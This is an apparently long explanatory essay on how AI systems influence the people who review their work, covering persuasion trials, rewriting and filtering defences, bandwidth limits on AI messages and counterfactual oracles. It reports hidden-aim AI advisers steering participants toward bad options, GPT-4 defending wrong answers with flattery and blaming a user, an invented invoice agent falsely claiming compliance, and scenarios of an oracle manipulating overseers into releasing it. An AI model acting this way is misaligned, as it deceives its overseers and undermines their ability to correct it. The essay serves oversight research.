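Even if all of these results are correct, the analysts may still have behaved sensibly. Both options were defensible, the arguments were honest, and the analysts knew little about farming. Taking a capable colleague's advice on a close call is not a failure. Herdağdelen and colleagues allow for this by leaving open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along".

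The agent also seems to have improved the work in other ways. 新智元 reports that graders who didn't know which analyses had used AI found serious flaws in 3 of the 50 done with the agent, compared with 6 of the 11 done by another 11 analysts without AI. The unaided analysts were also slower, taking a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. They had chosen to work without AI, so they may have differed from the others. Still, a cooperative that banned the agent to protect its analysts' independence could easily end up with worse analyses.

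Whether the agent moved analysts in the wrong direction, by Tarsney's test, depends on what they would have decided after hearing the best case for both options. If every analyst would then have preferred one of them, the coin would have favoured the other half the time. In about 36% of all decisions (half of the 72% that depended on the coin), the agent would have moved the analyst to an option they would have rejected on reflection. That would be movement in the wrong direction even if every sentence was honest. If the analysts would have been indifferent, the agent did no such harm. No group in the trial heard both cases, so we can't tell which of these is closer to the truth.

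A stronger reply, which does not depend on what the analysts would have preferred, is that other people learn something from an approval only if the reviewer would have refused a different proposal. In most of these decisions, the analyst would have approved the opposite choice if the agent had recommended it. The board would take the report for a qualified analyst's independent judgment, although much of it reflected the agent's preferences. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues draw the same conclusion about signatures in general, and advise organisations to decide which choices need a person's own judgment and to set aside time for them.

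The problem grows when many people use the same model. If ten analysts worked separately on the cooperative's data without AI, some would probably measure yield per hectare and others yield per cost, and the board would see from their disagreement that the question was open. If they all used the agent with its usual preferences, they might make the same choices, and the board would seem to have ten opinions when it had something closer to one. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in safety reviews of AI itself.

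An analyst can therefore make a reasonable decision to follow the agent and still deprive the organisation of the check it was relying on, so treating deferral mainly as a failing in the reviewer would be unfair and probably ineffective.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

Reviewers often have to reject something bad, but the coin-flip trial had no bad options. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which one option was best and some of the AI advisers tried to steer people away from it. PNAS published the study under a new title in September 2026.

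The 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some faced purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others faced personal difficulties, such as a fight with a close friend or criticism at work. Each situation had four options, and the researchers had designed one to be the best. The bad purchases included a nonexistent product and one that tied the buyer to a subscription. The bad responses to difficulties included avoidance and self-blame. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI adviser, and rated them again.

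A neutral adviser tried to serve the participant's interests. A second had a hidden aim, scored in its prompt as 100 points if the participant ended up with a particular bad option, 50 for a different bad option, and 0 for the best one. A third had a hidden aim and established manipulation tactics, such as charm and guilt.

| Adviser | Situation | Shifted to a bad option | Called the adviser helpful | Mentioned a possible ulterior motive |
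|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Purchases | 28.3% | 97.5% | 0% |
| Hidden aim | Purchases | 61.4% | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | Purchases | 59.6% | 78.9% | 28.9% |
| Neutral | Personal | 12.8% | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Hidden aim | Personal | 42.3% | 86.4% | 8.1% |
| Hidden aim and tactics | Personal | 41.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the 2025 version and are best read as approximate, because its abstract gives different rates for two of the purchase groups (35.8% for the neutral adviser and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim). Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), an account of the version in PNAS, reports that advisers with hidden aims made the odds of preferring the bad option roughly five to eight times higher. The biggest shifts were 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal difficulties.

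Giving the adviser manipulation tactics did not reliably increase its influence. For purchases, participants were more likely to become suspicious of the adviser given tactics, although about as many shifted to a bad option as with the adviser without them. An AI with a bad aim may therefore do better by just arguing its case. This fits what Akbulut and colleagues found about manipulative cues.

Sabour and colleagues did not test professionals, and their participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly. The advisers also had the participants' personality profiles and at least ten turns of conversation, which is more than many reviewers would allow an AI. Still, the study shows that the kind of influence seen in the coin-flip trial can lead people to worse choices, not just different ones. It is unclear how a professional would do against an AI with a hidden aim when there is a wrong answer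 to avoid and a record to check. A radiologist with the scan on the screen would surely be harder to mislead than someone choosing an imaginary fitness tracker, but neither trial shows how much harder.

### Consultants who questioned the model's answers

A reviewer who doubts an output will often ask the AI to explain or justify it. This went badly in a study that Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management. The study, *GenAI as a Power Persuader* by Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz, Steven Randazzo and three colleagues, followed 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to compare a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

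When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 tended to defend it more forcefully, even when it was wrong. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing". At first GPT-4 added statistics and other material to support its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort and openness, but kept the same conclusion. When challenged further, it used a wider mixture of claims to credibility, logical argument and attempts at rapport. It sometimes apologised for an error and then described it as minor. In one reply it blamed the consultant for the confusion, writing "it seems you did not provide any financial data".

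The study used GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and is now several generations old. Newer models may admit mistakes more readily, but they may also defend them better, given how they did against champion debaters. The exact sequence of apologies and flattery is probably less likely to carry over than the general problem that questioning an AI gives it another chance to persuade the reviewer.

Walsh describes how the model replied but does not report how often its replies changed a consultant's recommendation, or how consultants who questioned it compared with those who didn't. Consultants may also have pushed hardest when they already had good reason to doubt the model, in which case its most forceful replies would have come in the conversations where it was most often wrong. Reviewers should still want a model to defend a correct answer under pressure. A model that gave way to every challenge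 would be just as hard to learn from, because it would withdraw good answers as readily as bad ones.

### Whether reviewers can report their own compromise

Asking reviewers to flag any output that seems to have influenced them unduly would take little effort, but the evidence suggests that it would miss most cases. Analysts who always followed the agent were about as confident as the rest. Most people whose adviser was working against them still called it helpful, and fewer than a third volunteered any suspicion, even when the adviser used manipulation tactics. Salvi and colleagues found much the same among book buyers.

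Warning reviewers does not seem to help much. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a writing tool whose suggestions favoured one side. Their opinions moved towards that side without their noticing, and neither a warning beforehand nor an explanation afterwards prevented the shift. In *Why expertise won’t protect you from AI’s influence* (2026), Requarth describes a neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on grant proposals and isn't worried about its effect on her thinking, because her "mind is active". She can't tell by introspection how much of the thinking began with the AI, though an active mind may well improve her proposals.

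Self-reports are still worth collecting because a reported suspicion can be informative. In the purchase scenarios, 13% to 29% of participants with a hidden-aim adviser volunteered a suspicion, while none of those with a neutral adviser did. When a reviewer says that something feels wrong, a second reviewer should therefore check the output. But a lack of complaints is not evidence that an output is safe. Nonalgorithmic makes the same point about high satisfaction scores when hospitals survey their doctors about AI tools.

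Asking reviewers to justify their verdicts is a stricter test, but a compromised reviewer can pass it. In *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), Turner doubts that people can say how much they relied on an AI. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each analytical choice suits the question and how the conclusions would change under the alternatives. Most of the analysts in the coin-flip trial could have met the first requirement by repeating what the agent had told them. The second is better because the analyst has to run the analysis the other way to meet it, which would have shown many of them that their recommendation depended on a choice they had hardly considered.

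Measuring what reviewers do would be more reliable. If they record a view before reading the AI's, as some forensic examiners must do before they see potentially biasing information, the organisation can count how often they change it afterwards. Recording a view may also protect reviewers somewhat, although the analysts who had already taken a side were still easy to sway. Software could compare a reviewer's written reasons with the AI's output and send close matches to someone who has not read that output. A match would not prove there was a problem, since people also repeat good arguments. An organisation could also use the coin flip as an audit, randomising the AI's preference on harmless test cases to measure deferral without asking reviewers about it.

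### Whether questioning the AI is a safe check

A convincing reply is good evidence only if the AI would be less likely to give one when it is wrong. To take an invented example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is an 80% chance that a recommendation is sound. If the AI can defend a sound recommendation convincingly 95% of the time and an unsound one 90% of the time, a convincing defence should raise the reviewer's estimate only to about 81%. A reviewer should therefore learn little from a fluent defence by a system that can argue for almost anything. The agent in the coin-flip trial made a persuasive case for whichever option the coin selected, and a reviewer whose estimate rose to 95% after hearing its defence would have been better off not asking for one.

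Asking the AI for the best case against its own recommendation should be safer than asking it to defend itself. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest argument for each option, or ask for the user's opinion before giving their own. This would probably have helped their analysts, who mostly heard one side from an honest agent. It protects less well against an AI with a hidden aim, which could write a weak case for the option it wants the reviewer to reject.

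Kellogg and colleagues recommend checking facts outside the chat and asking for neutral, academic answers. They also suggest using other AI models to criticise the output. A second model may catch errors that a tired reviewer would miss, but if it shares the first model's preferences, its agreement adds little evidence. The reviewer also has to read the second model's arguments, which may be just as persuasive as the first's.

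The safest questions are those whose answers a reviewer can check herself. In the invoice case, a reviewer who asked the agent why it was sure that report.csv was suitable for the auditor would probably get a good argument. If she asked which rows the file contains, she could open it and count them, so the persuasiveness of the agent's answer would not matter. When she cannot check an answer, it would be sensible to stop after one reply and pass the question to a colleague who has not read the exchange. GPT-4's defences grew more forceful as the consultants persisted, and a reviewer who keeps pressing until she is satisfied may only be giving the AI more chances to find an argument that persuades her.

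## Proposals to filter or rewrite outputs before a person reads them

If reviewers can't reliably tell when an AI has influenced them, having software process the AI's text before they read it might help. Some alignment researchers have proposed that a weaker model rephrase what a stronger model writes. It could do this for every output, or only while the stronger model is new or shows signs of manipulating people. Ideally, the weaker model would keep the content but lack the skill to reproduce whatever made the wording persuasive. The proposal is attractive mainly because the weaker model can rewrite everything, so nobody has to detect the manipulation first.

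The same proposal would have a weaker model paraphrase what people write to the stronger model, so that the stronger model learns less about them. Developers would also not train the stronger model on feedback from people who had read its rewritten outputs, presumably because this could reward persuasion that survives rewriting.

### Four treatments of one paragraph

In the invoice case, suppose the agent adds this paragraph to its request to send report.csv to the auditor:

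> You've been the most careful reviewer on this project, so I'll keep this short. The auditor is waiting, and her deadline is five o'clock. The file has 412 rows and contains every figure she needs to confirm the totals. I think I removed the bank details. I've checked the file against your instructions, and it complies.

The last sentence is false, because the user allowed only summary totals. The claim about "every figure" is true but misleading. However, two details in the paragraph are useful to the reviewer. A file of summary totals probably wouldn't need 412 rows, and "I think" is a sign that the bank details may still be there.

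| Treatment | What reaches the reviewer | What the reviewer loses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing if the filter objects to the flattery, otherwise everything | The row count, the deadline and the doubt about the bank details |
| Redaction of the first two sentences | The last three sentences, unchanged | The deadline, which may be real |
| Rewriting | "The file has 412 rows, contains the figures needed to confirm the totals, excludes bank details and complies with the instructions. The deadline is 5 p.m." | The agent's doubt about the bank details, and the flattery as a warning sign |
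| Reduction to a fixed form | "Recipient: approved auditor. File: report.csv. Rows: 412. Complies with instructions: yes." | Anything the form has no field for, including the bank details |

The false claim still reaches the reviewer under every treatment except a filter that blocks the whole paragraph. A form may even make the claim more convincing, because a plain "yes" looks like the result of a check. The form would work much better if software filled it in from the activity log and added a field for raw invoice rows. The reviewer could then refuse the request at once.

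Removing the flattery also hides information about the agent, because a reviewer who saw it might reasonably wonder why an accounting tool was complimenting her. A pipeline that rewrites outputs should therefore keep the originals, and someone who isn't deciding on the request should check a sample of them.

### Why rewriting works better on tone than on facts

Dassanayake and colleagues suggest rewriting outputs, which they call paraphrasing, as one defence against manipulation by an AI system. They expect it to work best against non-rational persuasion, which depends on how a message presents information, and to do little against rational persuasion, deception or inducements, which work mainly through what the message means. For example, if the AI offers to finish the reviewer's overdue report, a weaker model can reword the message without removing the offer.

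A second AI system could instead monitor the conversation and flag suspicious messages. Dassanayake and colleagues think this would catch explicit threats and promises most easily. Rational persuasion is much harder to flag because it looks like the clear, well-argued work that people want from an AI. Deception may be the hardest, since a monitor that only reads the conversation cannot question the AI and would have to know a fact to notice that the AI left it out.

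They propose a separate step, called inquiry, for false claims. A second system questions the first about a claim and blocks it if the first system can't support it. In the invoice case, the second system might ask how the agent checked the file and which rows the file contains. Doing this for every claim would take a lot of computation, so they would reserve it for claims that matter to a decision or seem likely to be false. They leave possible collusion between the two systems as an open problem. When they published in 2025, no experiment had shown that any of the defences worked.

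The trials of AI persuasion suggest that rewriting would leave most of an AI's influence intact, because the number of factual claims predicted persuasion so well. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) came closer to a direct test. US adults who believed a conspiracy theory rated their belief from 0 to 100, discussed the theory with GPT-4, and rated their belief again. Belief fell by 10.9 points when the AI was told to argue against the theory with reasons and evidence, and by 11.6 points when it was told to inform people and not to persuade them. When it had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it told more stories and made more appeals to empathy, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

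Removing the instruction to persuade made no detectable difference, but removing the facts cut the effect by about two thirds. Some of the remaining 3.8 points may not have been due to persuasion, because belief also fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that talked with an AI about something unrelated.

The experiment changed the AI's instructions rather than rewriting its text, so an AI told only to inform may still have written persuasively. The comparisons could also reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points, so rewriting might reduce an AI's influence by a few points without such a study detecting it. Shortening the replies didn't detectably reduce their influence either, though it halved the word count and cut the number of claims by about a third.

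These results are encouraging for correcting conspiracy theories, where the facts mostly favour the AI's side. By Tarsney's test, participants would probably endorse, on reflection, much of the influence that survived. But a rewriter will preserve a one-sided selection of facts as faithfully as a fair one, and a reviewer may trust that selection more readily once the persuasive language is gone.

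### What gets lost in rewriting

A rewriter can also remove things the reviewer needs. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured this when models redact secrets, which are easier to define than persuasion. It used 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and listed 8,053 propositions, or small pieces of information, that a reader could infer from them. AI models edited each text to comply with a security policy, such as keeping instructors' names confidential. Another model then checked which propositions a reader could still infer.

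| Model and method | Sensitive propositions removed | Other propositions kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, deleting words and phrases | 41.8% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5-mini, one rewrite | 63.4% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, two rewrites | 68.5% | 55.8% |

GPT-5-mini with two rewrites removed 80.9% of the secrets, the highest share for any combination of model and method in the main results, but it also lost more than 60% of the harmless information. If a rewriter did this to an agent's report, the reviewer might be worse off than with the original, as were the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study who had less evidence.

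Rewriting can add errors too. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the texts, the originals did not support 3.36% of the statements in the new versions, or about one in 30. Some of these changes may have been harmless, such as replacing a real name with an invented one.

In another test, Jeon and colleagues gave a small model the text in pieces, as it would arrive in a live conversation. The model removed 55.2% of the sensitive propositions, compared with 64.1% when it had the full text, because later passages sometimes revealed that an earlier one was sensitive. A rewriter that handles an agent's messages one by one would have the same problem with persuasion that builds up over several messages.

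Removing flattery and urgency probably does less damage to the rest of an output than the benchmark suggests. Secrets are facts, so removing them can easily damage the facts around them, whereas a rewriter can delete a compliment without changing the row count. The tested models are also at least about a year old, and newer ones may do better. However, the models in the benchmark had a policy specifying what to remove. Nobody can write an equally clear policy for a misleading selection of true facts, because whether the selection misleads depends on what the agent left out.

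Expressions of doubt are especially easy to lose in rewriting. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) used a model to paraphrase harmful AI answers for a test dataset, to hide traces of the model that had written them. The paper notes that paraphrasing stripped out hedges and occasionally changed the exact meaning. It doesn't report how often, and the paraphraser was an old model that was not being used to protect a reader. But the same error turned "I think I removed the bank details" into "excludes bank details" in the invoice example. Losing a hedge is serious in review because hedges often show the reviewer what to check. A rewriter should be required to keep every expression of uncertainty, and software could check this by comparing the two versions.

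### Filters that look for manipulative wording

Filters are already fast and accurate at recognising plainly harmful text. Waibl and colleagues compared 33 systems for supervising language models on detection rate, false alarms, speed and cost. The leading systems detected 94% to 96% of harmful AI outputs. Qwen3Guard, a small model trained for this task, detected 95.8% with no false alarms, taking 0.13 seconds per output. The general-purpose GPT-5.2 did about equally well but took 1.12 seconds.

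Small differences in false-alarm rates matter when most outputs are harmless. Ministral 3B had the highest detection rate, 96.1%, but also flagged 6.9% of harmless outputs. If 10 of 1,000 outputs were harmful, it would withhold about 68 harmless ones along with nine or ten harmful ones. Reviewers would have to do without those 68 outputs or find another way to check them.

A filter for manipulation would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The dataset included harmful manipulation as a category but left out borderline cases, which are most of what a reviewer has to worry about. On jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards, the system with the highest detection rate caught 95.3% but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests, many of them similarly worded. Waibl and colleagues explain that such specialised systems respond more to the form of a request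 than to its intent. A filter trained on manipulative phrases might similarly withhold an honest warning because it sounds urgent.

A more basic problem is that Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, found only a weak link between manipulative cues and influence. They gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, they also told it to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, they didn't tell it to manipulate, and instructed it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. Another model then checked the conversations about public policy for eight kinds of manipulative cue, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency.

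At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of responses when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed participants' beliefs or behaviour on public policy, but they did differ on some measures in the finance and health experiments. For example, more people switched to the other health supplement after talking with the version told to manipulate.

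People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when people were already resisting. None of the cues was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

In the public policy conversations, a filter that withheld every response containing a cue would have withheld more than three times as large a share of responses from the version told to manipulate as from the other version, even though the two were about equally influential. Training could also reduce a model's flagged phrases without making it less influential, so a drop in flags is weak evidence that reviewers are safer. The cues are still worth recording, because an agent that tries to make a reviewer feel guilty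 needs investigating whether or not it succeeds. A wording filter is therefore more useful for detecting attempts at manipulation than for protecting reviewers from them.

Even a filter used only as an alarm will miss cases. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' scores at detecting persuasion fell by about 20% when the persuasion was subtle. The filter is also a language model, and the text it reads can mislead it.

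### Software that warns of a message's effect

Another option is to show reviewers the original text and tell them how it may influence them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) proposes an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models. Keeping the original text avoids the losses of rewriting, but a general warning may not be enough. Costello and colleagues warned one group that the AI would try to change their minds, and their belief in the conspiracy theory still fell by 9.1 points, which was not reliably different from the 10.9-point drop without the warning. The AI's arguments were mostly good, so people had little reason to resist them. But a reviewer who gets the same warning about every output will not learn which ones to resist.

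Two alignment researchers publicly disagreed about whether software could give more specific warnings. One imagined a future in which automated systems read most messages first and tell people what each message is meant to do. People could then decide whether to read it, or read it with its intended effect in mind.

The proponent's main argument was that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as creating one. Suppose an AI drafts many messages and sends the one most likely to get a reviewer's approval. To choose it, the AI has to predict how the reviewer will respond to each draft. Equally capable software could make the same prediction and warn the reviewer if a message is likely to get approval for a bad reason.

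The critic asked how this would work in a long, ordinary-looking conversation about what is right. An AI could choose every remark to lead the person towards a particular conclusion, and each remark could resemble something an honest person might say. The critic wanted an example of what the software would display to the person at that point. "This message will make you more likely to agree" would not help, since it is true of every good argument. If the software instead compared messages with what an uncompromised person would normally say, it might block people who had changed their minds for good reasons, and people's moral and philosophical progress would then depend on what the filters treated as normal.

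The proponent replied that software should assess how a message affects the reader's judgment, not whether its sender is compromised. One message would not be enough to tell whether a push towards a conclusion was manipulation or chance, but over several messages the software might detect that the reader's errors kept going in the same direction. The proponent granted that even capable software might be unable to tell whether the messages were misleading the reader or whether good reasoning led to that conclusion. The software has access to the message the AI sent but not to the alternatives the AI rejected. The proponent thought this limitation would matter only when the right answer depended on information that other people had but the reader and their software lacked.

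A company that runs its own model can partly avoid this difficulty by generating the alternatives itself. For each message, it could ask the model for ten more drafts and have software rank them alongside the original by how likely they are to win approval. An ordinary draft would come first about one time in eleven. If the originals came first for four messages in a row, that would be strong evidence of selection, because it would happen by chance only about once in 14,600 cases. Such selection is a realistic concern, because Hackenburg and colleagues used it to make models more persuasive. However, the comparison would fail if the model slanted every draft in the same direction. The company could add drafts from a different model, although the two models might share a slant.

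Unwanted influence is also easier to define in review than in a conversation about morality. In the invoice case, the software can compare the agent's paragraph with the user's instruction and the file. It could then show the reviewer a warning such as "This message says the file complies, but the file contains raw invoice rows, which the user told the agent not to send." The reviewer can check this warning in seconds, and the software does not need to decide what counts as good reasoning in general. The critic's objection is much stronger when the output is an argument and there is no such record to compare it with.

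The rephrasing proposal uses a weaker model because it should be less able to manipulate people, while the screening proposal, according to its proponent, needs a model about as capable as the one it checks. The reviewer would then have to decide how much to trust the screening model, since its warnings are also AI-written text meant to influence her decision.

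## Proposals to limit how much an AI can say to its overseer

Rewriters and screening models still leave the reviewer with AI-written text to read. A more drastic protection is to let the AI send only a few words, or a few bits, so that it has little room to persuade her. Alignment researchers developed several versions of this idea in the late 2010s for systems that might be far more persuasive than any person. They usually call the reviewer an overseer, because in many of their schemes she also helps to train the AI. The work is almost entirely theoretical, so it is more useful for its reasoning than as evidence that any particular limit is safe.

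### Christiano's argument for small pieces

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano starts by distinguishing lapses from attacks. If a person lapses on one day in a million, a large group of similar people can outvote them. An attack is a message, or a series of messages, that makes the reader stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the project. Ten copies of the same person can't outvote an attack, because the argument would persuade all of them.

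Christiano's name for the remedy is security amplification, which means combining people (or AI systems that imitate them) into a group that is harder to attack than any one member. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed, describes the aim as reducing the set of questions that would make the group "go insane". The argument has four premises:

1. Among all the messages that can corrupt a person, one is the simplest. Call its complexity A.
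2. A group can answer a hard question by splitting it into simpler ones, and splitting those again, until only basic questions remain.
3. Every basic question is simpler than A, so none of them can corrupt the person who answers it.
4. If every member of the group cooperates, the group as a whole does too.

If all four are true, a message complex enough to corrupt one person reaches the group only in harmless pieces, so corrupting the group would take a more complex message. Christiano hopes to build groups out of groups in this way until the simplest attack that works is too complex for anyone to find.

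The second premise needs a definition of complexity under which the pieces are simpler than the whole. Christiano imagines a well-meaning person picking questions at random and defines a question's complexity as −log p, where p is the probability that this person would pick it. With base-2 logarithms, a question picked one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits. Attacks are complex in this sense because a well-meaning person would rarely pick one by accident.

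Half the time, the imagined person picks a large question and then takes one of the smaller questions that come up in answering it. For example, "When did this happen?" might come up in asking whether an event helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Each large question that can lead to a smaller one makes the smaller one more probable and so lowers its complexity. If every question splits into 16 pieces, a piece is simpler than its parent as long as someone who saw only the piece would have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the parent. Each piece must therefore leave out about 5 bits of information about its parent. Christiano expected to replace this definition of complexity with a better one.

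The third premise is partly testable. Ten people who each tried a random question every 30 seconds for a year would get through about 2 million. Christiano guessed that aiming the search at likely attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often, which makes a test worth 100 million random questions look feasible. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million questions (about 27 bits) contain no attack, fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and unsure in between. These judgments are intuitions. A search that found nothing would also be weak evidence about messages rarer than the ones it covered, and a capable AI would look for attacks among those.

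### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight

Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, points out that people were using one name for two very different overseers. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants. Developers then train a new model on the combined results, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round.

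A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day for a task and can read as much of the material as time allows, including the assistants' answers. This is close to ordinary review. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and the same limit applies to the assistants' answers. She can pass material to other copies of herself without looking at it.

Saunders translates Christiano's range of 100 million to 10³⁰ possible inputs into about 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image. Even the shortened AI messages that matched coached debaters were longer, at 55 words.

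People can inspect a finite set of inputs if it is small enough. As Saunders notes, an organisation could record what the overseer does with every permitted input and replace her with the resulting lookup table. At 30 seconds per input, 100 million inputs would take about 400 years of full-time work. That is expensive but possible for a large team, but nobody could inspect 10³⁰ inputs. The lookup table also provides a test of the idea, because a low-bandwidth overseer cannot do a task that no number of lookup tables could do together.

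A game that Christiano played for three rounds illustrates how people could do useful work on such small inputs. Two debaters argued about an image before a judge who couldn't see it. One might claim that it showed a cat because it had pointed ears. If the other disagreed, the first would make a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separated the left ear from the background. They continued until they disagreed about a single pixel, which the judge could look at. Christiano thought an honest debater could win quite easily. A group could run the same steps in reverse, working up from pixels to lines, ears and an animal, without any member seeing the whole picture.

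Three rounds of a game are weak evidence. The debaters could also see the whole image, so they knew which pixels were worth arguing about. A group in which nobody sees more than a few pixels would first have to find the useful parts of the image, such as the ears.

### Answers from a short list

Christiano's scheme limits what each overseer reads, but designers can also limit what the AI can say. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) consider an oracle, an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible answer would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. If such an oracle could say anything, it would give an answer that leads people to release it.

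The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people already believe to be safe. In the extreme case, the list contains only "yes" and "no". A longer list might name the companies on a stock exchange, and the oracle would be asked which company's shares will do best over the next week. It would get a reward of 1 for naming the best performer, 0 for the worst, and a value in between for any other, based on its rank.

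The list protects people only if the oracle's reward depends on the current answer alone. Otherwise the oracle could spread a harmful message over several answers that each look safe. Using several oracles can create the same problem. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second. If nobody can check the first half until the second arrives, the two oracles can jointly deliver an unvetted 10-bit message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break into parts people can verify one at a time.

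Limiting the oracle to a short list of answers also doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If the oracle names a company, investors may buy its shares and push up the price. The best questions have a correct answer that stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. In review, "Which of these 32 files should I open first?" is a reasonable 5-bit question, because naming a file doesn't change its contents and the reviewer can open it to check. A bad answer could still lead her to open the wrong file and leave the important one unread.

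People can't directly check the answers to some questions, such as which of several research projects to fund. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. People can make that comparison subjectively, but the projects' own reports could sway their judgment and therefore the reward.

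### An illustration of influence per bit

A simple calculation with made-up assumptions illustrates how much a limit on bandwidth might reduce persuasion, though it is not an estimate for real reviewers. An AI that can send n bits has N = 2ⁿ possible messages. Suppose the messages' effects on a reader are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s, and the AI always picks the most influential message.

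Write M for the largest of the N effects. For any positive number t, the exponential of t times the average of M is at most the average of exp(tM), which is at most N × exp(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best t gives

expected influence ≤ s × √(2 ln N) = s × √(2n ln 2).

| Bits | Possible messages | Upper bound | Approximate value if effects are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2s | 0.6s |
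| 10 | 1,024 | 3.7s | 3.2s |
| 100 | About 10³⁰ | 11.8s | 11.5s |

If s were 2 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, the bounds would be about 2.4, 7.4 and 23.5 points. Influence grows much more slowly than bandwidth, so modest cuts in bandwidth would do little, as the persuasion trials also suggested. Christiano considered messages of roughly 100 bits unsafe and roughly 27 bits safe, but cutting a message from 100 bits to 27 would lower the bound only from 11.8s to 6.1s.

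Christiano's argument therefore seems to depend on a different assumption, that most messages are harmless and a few rare ones corrupt the reader outright. Suppose one message in a million is corrupting. A random set of 1,024 messages, the number that 10 bits can encode, has about a 0.1% chance of containing one. With 20 bits the chance is about 65%, and with 30 bits it is almost certain. Under this assumption, cutting the message length from 30 bits to 10 removes nearly all the danger.

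Such rare, extreme messages would make the distribution of effects heavy-tailed, so the square-root bound would no longer hold. For example, if messages with twice the effect were only four times as rare, the expected maximum effect would double with every two extra bits. We don't know whether messages' effects on people are heavy-tailed. The persuasion trials measured average effects, so they can't rule out a rare message with a far larger effect.

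Repetition also breaks the bound. A single 100-bit message has a bound of 11.8s. Ten 10-bit messages carry the same number of bits, but if their effects add up, the bound is ten times 3.7s, or about 37s. The AI may also learn from the reviewer's reaction to each message which one to send next. A designer who limits the size of each message would therefore also need to limit how many messages an AI can send about one decision, and probably how many one reviewer reads from it in a week. The count should include everything the AI controls that can carry information, such as the order of items or the time it takes to reply.

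### Rewarding only answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give long answers. It is meant to remove the oracle's reward for manipulating people, so that limiting its ability to manipulate them matters less.

On a small, random share of occasions, software hides the oracle's answer from everyone. The researchers call this an erasure. The software waits to see what happens, compares the outcome with the answer, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. On every other occasion the oracle gets no reward and is shut down before people read its answer. If erasures happen with probability p, the oracle's expected reward for answer o to a question about a quantity F is

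p × (expected score of o against F when nobody reads o) + (1 − p) × 0.

This expression does not include the answer's effect on its readers. The reward is always zero when people can read the answer, so an answer that would trick them into releasing the oracle gets no reward. If the score is minus the squared error, the best answer is the average value that F would have if nobody read the prediction. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram of what causes the oracle's reward, in which the actual state of the world no longer affects that reward.

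Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of predictions that people read should predict 10.5, because the profit is then also 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to predict 6, the profit the company would have made if nobody had read the prediction.

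This honesty can make the answers less useful. The network was describing a world without its own predictions, so its error fell to zero when nobody read its answers but not when people did. Sometimes people want that kind of prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) gives the example of asking about future risks, where a good warning should lead people to prevent what it describes. But for many decisions, people need to know what will happen after they act on the advice.

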